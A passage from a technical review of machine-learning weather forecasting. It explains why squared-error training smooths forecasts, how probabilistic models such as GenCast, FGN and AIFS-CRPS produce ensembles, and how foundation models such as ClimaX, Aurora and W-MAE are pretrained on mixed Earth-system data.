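In a forecast, each network takes 20 six-hour steps and passes its last states to the next network. FuXi-Medium therefore trains on five-day forecasts from FuXi-Short, the kind of input it receives in use. Running FuXi-Short for each training example would have taken too much memory and time, so Chen and colleagues ran it once over 2012 to 2017 and stored the results on disk.

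In tests on 2018 data, FuXi and GraphCast were about equally accurate up to seven days, and FuXi had lower errors after that. Comparisons within FuXi are more direct evidence that chaining the specialists helps, since FuXi and GraphCast differ in other ways too, and there chaining reduced errors at long lead times. FuXi's three networks all step six hours at a time, so the forecast also avoids Pangu-Weather's jumps between neighbouring hours. The chained forecast is still smoothed, because FuXi-Long is trained to minimise the average error for days 10 to 15, when many different weather patterns are still possible.

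## From a single averaged forecast to an ensemble

Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and FuXi each produce a single forecast from a given starting state, but the same starting state can lead to different weather. The input describes the atmosphere only partly, on a coarse grid and with errors from the analysis, so many real atmospheric states fit it. The training data therefore contain nearly identical inputs with different outcomes, and the network can produce only one forecast for all of them.

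### Why squared error yields the average

A squared loss, like the RMSE, favours the average of the possible outcomes, because the expected squared error splits into two parts. For an input x, an uncertain outcome Y and a forecast f:

E[(f − Y)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (f − E[Y | x])²

The expected squared error of a forecast f, given x, is the variance of the outcomes plus the squared difference between f and the conditional mean E[Y | x], the average of all outcomes that can follow x. The variance does not depend on the forecast, so the error is smallest when f equals the conditional mean.

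Suppose that, given today's state, a town has a 70% chance of reaching 32 °C on Friday and a 30% chance of reaching 40 °C, depending on whether a sea breeze arrives. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 0.7 × 32 + 0.3 × 40 = 34.4 °C, a temperature that never occurs. Its RMSE is 3.7 °C. A forecast drawn at random from the two temperatures, with the correct probabilities, is always a temperature that could occur, but its RMSE is 5.2 °C. The expected squared error doubles because the random draw has the same variance as the weather. If the town opens cooling centres at 38 °C, the averaged forecast never triggers them. A forecast trained on absolute error never triggers them either, because it always gives the median, 32 °C.

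The average also distorts quantities calculated from it. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 m/s from the west or from the east, its components average to zero and the forecast is calm. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) reports a large negative bias in wind speeds calculated from GraphCast's forecasts.

HRES, by contrast, was one physical run, which could predict a heatwave correctly, miss it or overestimate it. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) therefore object to comparing it directly with models that estimate a mean. Researchers still dispute how much this mismatch contributes to the learned models' reported weakness on record-breaking heat.

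### The double penalty

Squared error also favors a smooth forecast over a sharp one that gets a feature right but puts it in the wrong place. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in one grid cell and the forecast puts 10 mm in the cell next to it. The forecast is wrong by 10 mm in both cells, so its squared errors add up to 200. The total is 100 for a forecast of no rain and 50 for a forecast of 5 mm in each cell. Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because the sharp forecast is penalized both where it put the rain and where the rain fell.

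Physics-based models keep their storms sharp at long lead times, so they incur this penalty more often than smooth learned models. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, attributes at least part of Pangu-Weather's good RMSE to smoothing. He leaves open how large that part is, since learned models probably also correct some systematic errors of the IFS. Messori and colleagues describe a proposal for a fairer test, which applies the same statistical correction to both forecasts before scoring them.

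### What smoothing does to the physics

A power spectrum measures how much of a map's variation comes from waves of each length, so it shows the scales at which a forecast has lost detail. Bonavita compared the spectra of Pangu-Weather's forecasts from October 2018 to March 2019 with those of ERA5 and the IFS. The IFS stayed close to ERA5 down to wavelengths of about 200 km, at all lead times. Pangu-Weather had too little energy at wavelengths below 500 to 700 km, and it lost most of this energy in the first 24 hours. Its grid spacing is about 28 km, but by this measure its effective resolution is closer to 500 km.

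Smoothing also disturbed the relations between variables. Away from the equator, large-scale wind blows nearly along the lines of equal pressure, at a speed set by how steeply pressure changes across them. This is geostrophic balance. The small remainder, the ageostrophic wind, makes air converge, rise and produce rain. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts the ageostrophic wind weakened faster than the geostrophic wind, so the ratio between them drifted away from ERA5's as lead time grew. Bonavita also calculated vertical motion from the forecast winds over the sea and found it about 40% weaker than in IFS forecasts run at ERA5's resolution. The balance and vertical-motion figures come from only a few days in September 2023, but the spectra from six months of forecasts show the same loss of small-scale motion.

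However, Pangu-Weather does not behave exactly like an ensemble mean. ECMWF's ensemble mean keeps its fine detail for the first day, when the members still agree, and loses energy in the large weather systems by day five. Pangu-Weather loses fine detail at once and keeps too much energy in the large systems. This is probably because it makes a five-day forecast by chaining five one-day estimates, none of which averages over the possible outcomes for day five.

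*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) reports a different fault in Bris, a learned model with a fine grid over the Nordic region and a coarser one elsewhere. Bris smoothed the large-scale fields but also produced noise at the finest scales, which caused unrealistic departures from geostrophic balance. Filtering out the noise largely restored the balance.

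Starting a smooth model from several slightly different analyses does not produce a good ensemble. Price and colleagues tried this with GraphCast, using disturbances from ERA5's ensemble plus additional random ones. The members stayed too similar, and the ensemble had a better CRPS than IFS ENS on only 27% of targets. Bonavita cites related work in which tiny disturbances grew far too slowly in Pangu-Weather. Developers therefore changed the training in two ways.

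### GenCast: turning noise into a possible next state

GenCast is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It draws one state from the distribution of states that could follow the current one.

Price and colleagues took the true change in the weather over 12 hours and added random noise of random strength. They trained the network to recover the clean change from this noisy map, the noise strength and the two preceding weather states. The loss was still squared error, so the network learned to give the average of all the clean changes that fit its input. But that input includes the noisy map, which narrows down the possibilities as the noise decreases.

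The two-temperature example shows how this leads to a definite outcome. Suppose the noisy value for the town is 38 °C. If the noise has a standard deviation of 8 °C, that value gives little information, and the best estimate is 34.8 °C, close to the plain average. If the standard deviation is 2 °C, the value almost rules out 32 °C, and the best estimate is 39.7 °C.

To make a forecast, GenCast runs this process in reverse:

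1. It fills a map with pure noise, 80 times as strong as a typical 12-hour change.
2. The network estimates the clean change, given the noise and the last two weather states.
3. A solver moves the map part of the way towards that estimate, which leaves a slightly weaker noise.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat over 20 noise levels, until no noise remains.
5. GenCast adds the finished change to the current state and starts the next 12 hours with new noise.

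If the network's estimates were perfect, about 70% of the random starting maps would end at 32 °C for the town, about 30% would end at 40 °C, and none would end at the average of 34.4 °C.

Each solver step calls the network twice, except the last, which calls it once. Each 12 hours of forecast therefore takes 39 calls, and a 15-day forecast takes 1,170, or about eight minutes on one Google TPU v5 chip. Price and colleagues draw the noise as spherical waves because independent noise in each cell of a latitude–longitude grid would be too fine-grained near the poles. Training took five days on 32 chips and never included a rollout.

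The individual members of GenCast's ensemble remain sharp. Price and colleagues illustrate this with forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. Single members had nearly the same power spectrum as ERA5 even 15 days ahead, while the mean of 50 members was as blurred as GraphCast's forecast.

### Training directly on the score of a small ensemble

The other remedy replaces squared error with the CRPS. Training runs the network two or more times from the same state, with different random numbers each time, and scores the resulting small ensemble against ERA5. Because the score gives credit for spread among the forecasts, the network learns to use the random numbers to produce different outcomes.

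The plain formula penalises small ensembles, so with so few members it would teach the network the wrong probabilities. The adjusted estimator, called the fair CRPS, avoids this. For members x₁ to x_M and truth y, it is:

fair CRPS = (1/M) Σ |x_j − y| − 1/(2M(M−1)) Σ |x_j − x_k|

The plain formula divides the second sum by 2M² instead, so a two-member ensemble gets only half the credit for spread that it should. In the two-temperature example, a truthful two-member ensemble has an average plain score of 2.52, which is worse than the 2.4 of an ensemble that always forecasts 32 °C. With two members, the best average plain score comes from giving 40 °C a 10% chance instead of the true 30%. With 16 members, it comes from giving 40 °C about a 29% chance. Under the fair score, the truthful ensemble scores 1.68, the 32 °C ensemble still scores 2.4, and the best probability to give 40 °C is the true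 30%.

The fair score has a flaw too, because with two members it is zero whenever one equals the truth exactly, however far off the other is. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out in *AIFS-CRPS* that an exact match becomes more likely with the low-precision numbers that speed up training. Their "almost fair" score mixes 95% of the fair version with 5% of the plain one. This penalizes the outlying member again, and in the example it shifts the best probability only from 30% to 29.5%.

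### Where the randomness enters

AIFS-CRPS, which ECMWF now runs as AIFS ENS, draws separate random numbers for each of the 40,320 points of its internal grid. A small network converts them into scale factors and offsets, which adjust the values inside each layer of the main network. Neighbouring points receive unrelated noise, so the network has to learn to turn this noise into weather patterns.

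FGN, which Google DeepMind also calls WeatherNext 2, draws only 32 random numbers for the whole globe at each step. The same 32 numbers adjust every layer at every location, so each ensemble member effectively uses a slightly different network. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained four such networks from different random starting parameters, and each produces a quarter of the ensemble (*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*). The 32 numbers represent the unpredictability of the weather, and the four networks represent uncertainty about the right model.

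FourCastNet 3 receives eight random fields that vary smoothly in space and gradually in time. Their patterns range from planetary size down to less than 200 km. At each step, a field keeps about 37% of its previous values and adds new noise. In *FourCastNet 3*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) took this method from ECMWF's work on random perturbations for physics-based ensembles. They first trained the network with the plain CRPS and 16 members, because the fair version was sometimes unstable early in training. They then switched to the fair version with two members and later four.

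| | GenCast | AIFS-CRPS | FGN | FourCastNet 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss | Squared error in removing noise | Almost fair CRPS at each point | Fair CRPS at each point | CRPS at each point and for each spherical wave |
| Parameters | 57 million | 229 million | 180 million in each of 4 networks | 711 million |
| Time step | 12 h | 6 h | 6 h | 6 h |
| Network calls per 15-day member | 1,170 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
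| Time per 15-day member | 8 min (TPU v5) | 4 min (A100 GPU) | Just under 1 min (TPU v5p) | 1 min (H100 GPU) |

The times come from different chips, so small differences mean little. FGN is faster than GenCast mainly because it needs only one network call per time step, even though its network is much larger and it produces twice as many steps. Lang and Magnusson point out in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that a single call per step also makes it practical to train on rollouts, and they report that AIFS-CRPS was more accurate than diffusion models in tests.

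### Plausible maps from a loss applied point by point

The CRPS scores each variable at each place separately, so it doesn't measure whether a map is realistic as a whole. Bonev and colleagues illustrate this by taking a perfect ensemble and shuffling its members independently at every grid point. Each point keeps the same set of values, so the score does not change, but every map now mixes values from different members. If a heatwave will bring 40 °C to two neighbouring towns or to neither, the shuffled maps often show 40 °C in one and 32 °C in the other.

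FourCastNet 3 addresses this by adding a CRPS for each spherical harmonic coefficient to its loss, alongside the score at each grid point. The added score penalises a patchwork map because such a map has far too much energy in short waves.

FGN has no such term, yet its maps are plausible. Alet and colleagues think the reason is the 32 shared numbers, though they present this as an intuition and not a guarantee. The output of one step contains 87 million values, but for a given input they can vary in only 32 independent ways. FGN can't vary the forecasts for neighbouring towns independently, because a change in any of the 32 numbers affects the whole globe through the same parameters. The easiest way to get the right spread everywhere is probably for each number to control a coherent pattern, such as a front that arrives earlier or later.

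Tests suggest that FGN learns realistic relations between places and between variables. One test averaged forecasts over regions from 120 to 3,828 km across and calculated the CRPS of those averages, which rewards correct relations between places. FGN's scores were on average 8.7% better than GenCast's, although GenCast's training targets whole maps. FGN was also better at forecasting the difference in geopotential between 300 and 500 hPa, which depends on two outputs agreeing with each other. A smaller FGN, with a single network and no rollout training, still beat GenCast on almost all measures, so size and multiple networks don't explain the result. For tropical cyclones, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN reproduced the relation between wind and pressure in its fine-tuning data, once its errors in the intensity of each were removed.

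Some of FGN's high-altitude humidity maps show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that the limit of 32 numbers is slightly too tight and forces false relations between neighbouring points.

### Noise at small scales

Models trained on squared error lose fine detail, but their probabilistic successors tend to produce too much of it. In an early version of AIFS-CRPS, the smooth contours of the 500 hPa map had become wiggly by day 12. The model added a predicted change to the full previous state, so to move a feature it had to cancel it exactly at its old position, and small errors accumulated. Lang and colleagues now coarsen the previous state to a grid of about 300 km before adding the change. A slight excess of small-scale energy remains, but it no longer grows.

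Bonev and colleagues regard such a cut-off as ad hoc, and FourCastNet 3 predicts the new state directly instead. At 15 days, the energy of its ensemble members was within 20% of ERA5's at every wavelength. FGN has extra energy at wavelengths near 100 km in some fields. One of its networks produced unstable rollouts during development. Alet and colleagues found the fault by examining the spectra and replaced the network with one trained from a different random start.

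A correct spectrum does not prove that the motion is correct, because random noise with suitably scaled waves would have the same spectrum. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) therefore tested how energy moves between scales in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. They ran 50-member, five-day forecasts with AIFS ENS, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based solver for large-scale motion with a neural network for smaller processes. In the IFS ensemble, small scales lost energy over the forecast and the largest scales gained it, as theory predicts.

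The three purely learned models had realistic amounts of energy but did not reproduce this transfer. AIFS ENS and GenCast, whose noise is unrelated from point to point, accumulated energy at small scales. NeuralGCM reproduced the transfer but had too little energy at scales of a few hundred kilometres. Its members also started with less than a tenth of the IFS ensemble's spread at 400 km, and their spread remained smaller, although small errors should grow fastest at that scale. All the forecasts began on one date in June 2021, chosen for strong thunderstorms over North America, so the size of these faults on other days is uncertain.

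### Too much or too little confidence

Because CRPS computed from a small ensemble can reward spread too little, some researchers have suggested that training on it makes forecasts overconfident. The evidence so far is mixed. FGN's spread matches its errors closely at all lead times. Wessel and colleagues found that record heat over land in 2022 occurred about 0.97 times as often as FGN forecast, where 1 would be perfect.

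The first operational AIFS ENS was underconfident for many upper-air variables, with more spread than error. Lang and Magnusson think this is because it shares its initial conditions with IFS ENS, and ECMWF enlarges the perturbations in them to suit the IFS's larger errors. AIFS-CRPS, however, had too little spread in its rainfall forecasts, which fell behind those of IFS ENS after about day eight. FourCastNet 3 has slightly too much spread on the first day and slightly too little for some days afterward. GenCast's operational version matches spread to error slightly less well than FGN in the first five to seven days. Chalumeau and colleagues found calibration errors in both models' tropical cyclone forecasts.

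## How models are pretrained on mixed Earth system data

The learned models described so far are trained mainly on ERA5, and only to forecast. Developers of foundation models add other data, such as climate simulations, satellite measurements and station records, and intend the network to serve several purposes. Pretraining therefore needs a task and an input format that work with all of these datasets.

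### Targets that come from the data

Self-supervised learning trains a network on targets taken from the data itself, rather than on labels that people supply, such as "cyclone" on a satellite image. Masked pretraining hides part of a weather map and scores the network on how well it restores the missing part. Next-step prediction scores the network on how well it predicts later weather, for example six hours ahead. Neither method needs labels, and Man, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *W-MAE* that large parts of the weather record have none.

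GraphCast's training is also self-supervised by this definition, though papers use different names for the same training steps. *ClimaX* (Nguyen, Brandstetter and colleagues, 2023) calls its forecasting task self-supervised, while *The WeatherGenerator* (Luise, 2026) classes forecast training as supervised.

A foundation model is trained on broader data than GraphCast and reused for other tasks. Like GraphCast, though, weather foundation models are mostly pretrained by forecasting, according to *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (2025). W-MAE is a borderline case because Man and colleagues pretrained it on ERA5 alone but then adapted it to forecast both the general state of the atmosphere and rainfall.

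### Why the datasets do not fit together

FourCastNet's first layer accepts exactly 1,280 numbers per patch. A dataset that lacks one of the 20 variables supplies only 1,216, and the layer cannot process them. Weather datasets differ in many such ways:

- **Variables.** Each climate model in CMIP6 publishes its own selection.
- **Levels.** One dataset may have 13 pressure levels and another 37.
- **Grids.** Spacing ranges from a few kilometres to several hundred, and weather stations have no grid at all.
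- **Gaps.** A satellite in polar orbit measures a strip of the Earth at a time, and cloud blocks some instruments.
- **Biases.** The same quantity can be systematically too warm or too wet in one dataset and not in another.

The extra data are worth the trouble because the historical record is limited. ERA5 gains only one year of data each year, whereas CMIP6 contains simulations from about 100 climate models. Nguyen and colleagues pretrained ClimaX on simulations from five of them, with states every six hours from 1850 to 2015. If all five cover the whole period, they provide about 1.2 million states, compared with the 54,020 used to train FourCastNet.

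ClimaX combines datasets that use different grids by interpolating them all to a common grid. One version has a spacing of 5.625° and another has 1.40625°, about 156 km at the equator. This is simple, but it removes most of the detail in storms and fronts.

### ClimaX: separate tokens for each variable

ClimaX handles different sets of variables in three steps.

1. The network cuts the map of each variable into patches separately, so each variable has its own set of tokens. On the finer grid, with patches of 4 × 4 points, one variable gives 2,048 tokens, and 48 variables give 98,304.
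2. At each position on the map, the network merges the tokens of all variables into one. This brings the total back to 2,048.
3. It adds information about the position and the lead time to each merged token, and passes the tokens through eight transformer layers. A final small network turns them back into weather maps.

The merging step uses cross-attention. It works like the attention in Pangu-Weather, but with a single learned query vector q in place of one query per token:

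z = Σ_v a_v · V_v, with a_v = SoftMax( q · K_v / √D )

K_v and V_v are the key and value for variable v, and D is their length. If a dataset has no humidity data, the sum has fewer terms and the weights spread over the remaining variables. The output z has the same size either way, so the transformer layers don't have to handle a varying number of variables.

Merging also saves a great deal of computation, because 48 times as many tokens would mean 48² = 2,304 times as many comparisons.

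The separate tokens also make ClimaX easier to adapt. For a task with variables absent from pretraining, Nguyen and colleagues replace the final prediction network and the layers that create the tokens, but keep the pretrained merging step and transformer layers.

### Aurora: a fixed internal atmosphere

Aurora, a model from Microsoft Research with 1.3 billion parameters, accepts data with different grids and numbers of pressure levels. It consists of an encoder, a processor and a decoder (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, 2024). The encoder converts any input into a three-dimensional latent state, an internal representation of the atmosphere with a fixed number of layers that do not have to match real pressure levels.

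The encoder relies on the Perceiver, a network design whose output size does not depend on the size of its input. A Perceiver uses the same cross-attention as ClimaX's merging step, but with several learned queries. At each horizontal position, query q_k collects information from every pressure level ℓ in the dataset:

z_k = Σ_ℓ SoftMax( q_k · K_ℓ / √D ) · V_ℓ, for k = 1 to N

The sum has 13 terms for a dataset with 13 levels and 37 terms for one with 37, but there are N latent layers either way.

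The processor, a 3D transformer with shifted windows like Pangu-Weather's, advances the latent state by six hours. The decoder, also Perceiver-based, turns the result back into the variables and levels the user wants. All datasets share the processor, so each can help it learn how the atmosphere moves.

### Missing data and differing biases

Aurora's pretraining used maps with no missing values. When Bodnar and colleagues later adapted the model to ocean waves, they had to add support for missing values, because wave height is undefined over land or sea ice.

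The Earth System Foundation Model (ESFM), from a Swiss-led group, is designed to handle missing data (Ozdemir, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Earth System Foundation Model (ESFM)*). It keeps the main structure of Aurora but gives each variable its own tokens. These tokens exchange information through attention before the network merges the variables, to keep temperature, pressure and humidity at one place consistent. A learned "missing" token replaces any patch that has no data. According to the group's conference abstract, *ESFM* (2026), the model uses separate input layers for grids of very different resolution and treats a weather station as a patch of a single point. Ozdemir and colleagues tested the model on satellite images in which only 3% of the pixels held data.

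This tolerance for gaps depends on training as well as design. One released version of ESFM, an eight-member ensemble with about 115 million parameters, comes from a network trained only on complete maps. The ESFM model card advises against using this version with sparse or missing inputs.

None of these designs removes the differences in bias between datasets. A network trained on five climate models also learns their errors, which fine-tuning on ERA5 has to correct. cBottle, a generative model trained on both ERA5 and a kilometre-scale simulation, receives a label that identifies the dataset, as *GCMagicc v1* (2026) describes. The label lets the network learn what the datasets have in common and still produce output in the style of either one.

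Labeling each dataset does not establish which one is right. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) warns that once a model has learned from observations, reanalyses and free-running simulations together, it will be almost impossible to quantify the reliability of a signal in its output, such as a change in how often an event occurs as the climate warms. More data from physics-based models may therefore improve a foundation model's forecasts while making its climate statistics harder to check.

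### Filling in hidden patches

W-MAE is the simplest example of masked pretraining on weather data. Man and colleagues treated each ERA5 state as an image with 20 channels, one for each variable, and cut it into patches. The training program hid 75% of the patches at random. An encoder processed the visible patches, and a decoder received the result, with placeholders at the hidden positions, and filled in the rest. The loss is

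L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i in M} ‖x̂_i − x_i‖²

M is the set of hidden patches, |M| is the number of hidden patches, x_i is the true content of patch i, and x̂_i is the network's reconstruction of it. The loss excludes visible patches because the network could reproduce them by copying.

Hiding patches makes the training task harder but reduces the computation required. With patches of 16 × 16 points, the ERA5 grid has 4,050 patches, but the encoder processes only about 1,000 of them, so it makes about a sixteenth as many comparisons between patches. Man and colleagues also limited the decoder's attention to one dimension of the patch grid, which made training 1.2 times faster.

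The mask ratio is the share of patches hidden from the network. When it is low, the network can fill in a hidden patch by interpolating from its neighbours. If patches are hidden at random, the chance that all eight neighbours of a hidden patch are also hidden is about 2% at a mask ratio of 60% (0.6⁸), 10% at 75%, and 43% at 90%. When all eight are hidden, the network has to use weather from farther away.

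Man and colleagues found that a masking ratio of about 60% gave the best reconstruction. They chose 75% because it was almost as good, used 8% less memory and saved nearly four minutes on each pass through the data. Their comparison measured only reconstruction, so it does not show which ratio would give the best forecasts.

Studies of satellite images compare masking ratios by their effect on later tasks. In *WaveMAE* (2025), 75% gave more consistent results than 60% or 90%. *NeighborMAE* (2026) used pairs of overlapping images and found that the best ratio rose from 75% to 85% when both showed the same area, since each image then shows part of what is masked in the other. The gains were at most one percentage point, but the best ratio probably depends on redundancy in weather data too. The 500 hPa height field is smooth enough for a network to interpolate over long distances, while rainfall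 can change completely from one patch to the next, so a single ratio for all variables is a compromise.

### Why the shape of the mask matters

What the network learns depends on which data are hidden. W-MAE hides all 20 variables in each masked patch, so the network learns how weather in one place relates to weather nearby. It is not trained to infer the wind at a point from the pressure and temperature at the same point.

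Hiding whole variables during training gives a model practice at working with incomplete inputs. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) tested this method on ACE, a learned climate model. The network needs a signal showing which variables are hidden, because a zero in the input could be either a placeholder or a real value. An extra input map that marks the hidden variables worked better than passing the same information to the network's normalisation layers.

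Masks can also cover time. Suppose a station's pressure was 1008 hPa at 06:00 and 1000 hPa at 18:00. A network filling in the noon value can guess 1004 hPa without having learned how weather systems move. If the program hides everything after 06:00, the network has to forecast the noon value. *Foundation-Style Pretraining for Scalable and Transferable Distributed PV Forecasting* (2026), on predicting solar power, draws the same distinction. Random masks leave some future values visible and expose the network to many kinds of gap, while masks over the whole future match the conditions of a real forecast.

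*AtmoRep* (2023), by Lessig, Luise and colleagues, used masks over both space and time. Its tokens are small blocks of ERA5, each covering an area and several hours. The network predicts an ensemble of possible values for each hidden token, whereas W-MAE predicts one. A single prediction would blur hidden storms, as in GraphCast's longer forecasts, but an ensemble can represent several possibilities consistent with the surrounding data.

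Lessig and colleagues could use AtmoRep for some purposes without further training because the pretraining task includes filling gaps in time. The model forecasts the next few hours when the latest tokens are hidden, and estimates the weather between two known times when the middle ones are hidden.

### Predicting a later state

ClimaX pretrains by forecasting. For each state, the training program draws a lead time between 6 and 168 hours, gives it to the network as an input, and scores the forecast with a latitude-weighted squared error. The network can forecast at any of these lead times in a single call, without a rollout.

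Training on random lead times teaches the network both fast and slow changes. It also teaches the network to smooth its forecasts, because more than half of the sampled lead times are longer than three days, and at that range blurred maps have lower squared error.

Bodnar and colleagues pretrained Aurora with a fixed six-hour step and a mean absolute error loss. Six hours is short enough for the outcome to be nearly certain, so smoothing matters much less in a single step. The training data covered more than a million hours of forecasts, analyses, reanalysis and climate simulations, about three times as many hours as Pangu-Weather was trained on. Pretraining took 150,000 updates, or about two and a half weeks on 32 A100 GPUs.

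Next-step prediction teaches a network how the atmosphere moves, but reconstructing a single map does not. W-MAE was pretrained by reconstruction, so it needed fine-tuning before it could forecast. However, next-step prediction gives a network no practice with missing data if the inputs are always complete. Man and colleagues also argue that forecast training produces "lazy" networks, which predict the next step well but accumulate errors over many steps. They believe masked pretraining reduces this problem because the network first learns the structure of the data. They compared W-MAE with a FourCastNet trained only on single steps, without its usual second phase on two steps, so their results do not show that masking is better than rollout training.

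Short steps are also poorly suited to learning slow influences. Over six hours, the weather depends almost entirely on the present state of the atmosphere, so learning how sea surface temperature affects the weather weeks later barely reduces the loss.

Prithvi WxC, from IBM and NASA, combines the two approaches. The 2.3-billion-parameter model trained on 160 variables from the MERRA-2 reanalysis, learning to predict a later state from an input with parts hidden, so it had to both fill in missing data and forecast. Using a single reanalysis avoids conflicts between datasets, but the model also learns MERRA-2's particular errors.

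| Model | Pretraining data | What the network must predict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClimaX | Five CMIP6 climate models | The state 6 to 168 hours later |
| W-MAE | ERA5 | Hidden patches of the same state |
| AtmoRep | ERA5 | An ensemble of values for hidden blocks of space and time |
| Prithvi WxC | MERRA-2 | Hidden parts and later states |
| Aurora | Forecasts, analyses, reanalysis and climate simulations | The state 6 hours later |
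| ESFM | ERA5, CMIP6, satellite and station data | The state 6 hours later, in some versions from incomplete input |

Researchers do not yet know which of these tasks gives the most useful network. The models differ in data and size as well as in training. Hickman, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning representations from different pre-training strategies in the WeatherGenerator* that few studies have examined how well training methods from image recognition carry over to the atmosphere. The choice of data may matter as much as the task. Beucler and colleagues point out that in Aurora's experiments, extra datasets improved results for most variables, but poorly matched datasets could make results for some variables worse.

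### WeatherGenerator: from hidden data to latent targets

WeatherGenerator is a four-year European project that ECMWF coordinates. It began in February 2025 with 16 organisations, and AtmoRep's developers now direct users of their code to it, according to Ecosyste.ms' *AtmoRep*. The plan in ECMWF's *WeatherGenerator project aims to recast machine learning for Earth system modelling* treats each dataset as a stream and hides large parts of every stream during training. A network that can fill in any stream from the others can perform several standard tasks:

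| Input | Output | Task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observations | Analysis | Data assimilation |
| Analysis | Analysis at a later time | Forecasting |
| Model output on a grid | Station measurements | Correcting a forecast for a particular place |
| Coarse global model | Fine local model | Downscaling |

The project began with forecasting. Luise reported that by April 2026 it had a transformer-based forecasting model that worked with several resolutions and used data from satellites and ground stations. The next step was self-supervised training, which had moved from filling in weather values to matching latent representations, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally.

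This method uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. Both receive the same ERA5 state with different parts hidden. The loss is the difference between their latent representations, so the student learns to produce the same description of the atmosphere from different partial inputs. Only the student learns from the loss. The teacher's parameters θ_T follow the student's parameters θ_S slowly:

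θ_T ← m · θ_T + (1 − m) · θ_S

With m = 0.99, for example, each update moves the teacher 1% of the way towards the student. If both networks could adjust freely to reduce the loss, they could produce the same output for every input, which would match perfectly but carry no information about the input. The slow update prevents this. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) calls the problem representational collapse, and credits the unequal treatment of the two networks with preventing it.

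Latent targets can leave out details that the network may be unable to infer from the visible data, such as the position of a single shower over the Congo. A loss on rainfall values would penalise the network for getting these details wrong. But latent targets may also leave out something a later user needs, and a low loss no longer means a small error in degrees or millimetres.

Hickman and colleagues therefore test the result with linear probes. They freeze the pretrained network and train only a linear formula that predicts a weather quantity from the network's latent representation. If the formula is accurate, the representation contains that quantity in a form that is easy to extract. Luise describes a related test in which the team pretrained on ERA5 and then decoded measurements from IASI, an infrared satellite instrument absent from the pretraining data. She also reported that the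 new method did not yet forecast as well as the team's forecasting model, and that there is "no guarantee" that one general model will work better than several specialised ones.

Contrastive learning trains a network to give matching inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs different ones. *Contrastive Learning Boosts Deterministic and Generative Models for Weather Data* (2026) found that, on ERA5, the resulting latent space was better than an autoencoder's for forecasting, generating weather states and classification. *GAIA* (2025) trains on satellite images, filling in hidden patches to learn local detail and using student–teacher training to learn large-scale structure.

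### OmniCast: generating a forecast by filling in the future

Masking can also replace the rollout. *OmniCast* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2025), which is designed for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, treats the entire future as one large gap to fill. It uses the same kind of masked training but is not a foundation model, because it is trained only to forecast.

A separate network first compresses each weather state into a small grid of latent tokens, each a list of numbers. Tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which image generators often use, lose too much information for weather. With 100 variables and a grid four times coarser in each direction, a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens would compress the data about 3,900-fold, while tokens of 16 numbers each would compress it 100-fold.

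During training, the program hides between 50% and 100% of the future tokens, and a transformer processes the starting state and whatever remains visible. For each hidden token x_i, the loss asks how probable the true value was:

L = average over masks of Σ_{i hidden} −log p( x_i | c, x̄ )

Here c is the starting state and x̄ is the partly hidden future. A small diffusion network represents the probabilities and learns by removing noise from one token at a time, much as GenCast does for a whole map. A squared-error term for the first ten future states improves accuracy at short lead times. Nguyen and colleagues left it out for later states because a single best guess means little once the weather is unpredictable.

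A forecast begins with every future token hidden. In each iteration, the transformer processes the starting state and the tokens filled in so far, and the diffusion network then generates values for a random selection of the remaining tokens. Early iterations fill in fewer tokens than later ones because less context is available. With four iterations, the usual cosine schedule leaves 92%, 71%, 38% and then 0% of the tokens hidden. Repeating the process with different random numbers gives an ensemble.

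The order has nothing to do with time, so OmniCast may fill in part of day 30 before part of day 3. Errors therefore cannot build up from one day to the next as they do in a rollout, although a poor token from an early iteration still affects the tokens filled in later. Training on the whole sequence also rewards learning the slow influences that a six-hour step largely misses. *Masked Token Models as a paradigm for probabilistic forecasts* (Thümmel, Ebmeier and colleagues, 2026) also proposes masked models for forecasting and describes them as highly efficient. Nguyen and colleagues found that OmniCast is 10 to 20 times faster than leading ensemble models in the medium range, with competitive accuracy, and that its main advantage in skill comes at lead times of two to six weeks.

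## What pretraining adds to forecasting

A foundation model may forecast well because its network is large, because its developers tuned it carefully, or because it learned something useful in pretraining. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers train the same network twice on the same task data, once from the pretrained parameters and once from random ones (training from scratch), and compare the errors. Several of the best-known results lack this control. They compare a pretrained model with a physics-based system or a different learned model, which shows that the model works but not that pretraining is the reason.

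### Comparisons with the same network trained from scratch

Aurora's air-pollution forecasts show the largest gain. Bodnar and colleagues fine-tuned Aurora on data from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), which runs the IFS with extra modules for chemistry and aerosols. The fine-tuned model forecasts five gases and three size classes of airborne particles up to five days ahead, and none of these variables appeared in the pretraining data. On every target, it beat the same network trained from scratch, by 54% on average.

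Part of that gain may not come from pretraining. The team fine-tuned Aurora first on a CAMS reanalysis for 2003 to 2021, then on CAMS analyses from October 2017 to May 2022, which are better but cover a shorter period. They write in one place that the network trained from scratch used the analyses, and in another that it used the same data as Aurora. If it was not trained on the reanalysis, the 54% includes the benefit of Aurora's extra years of training data.

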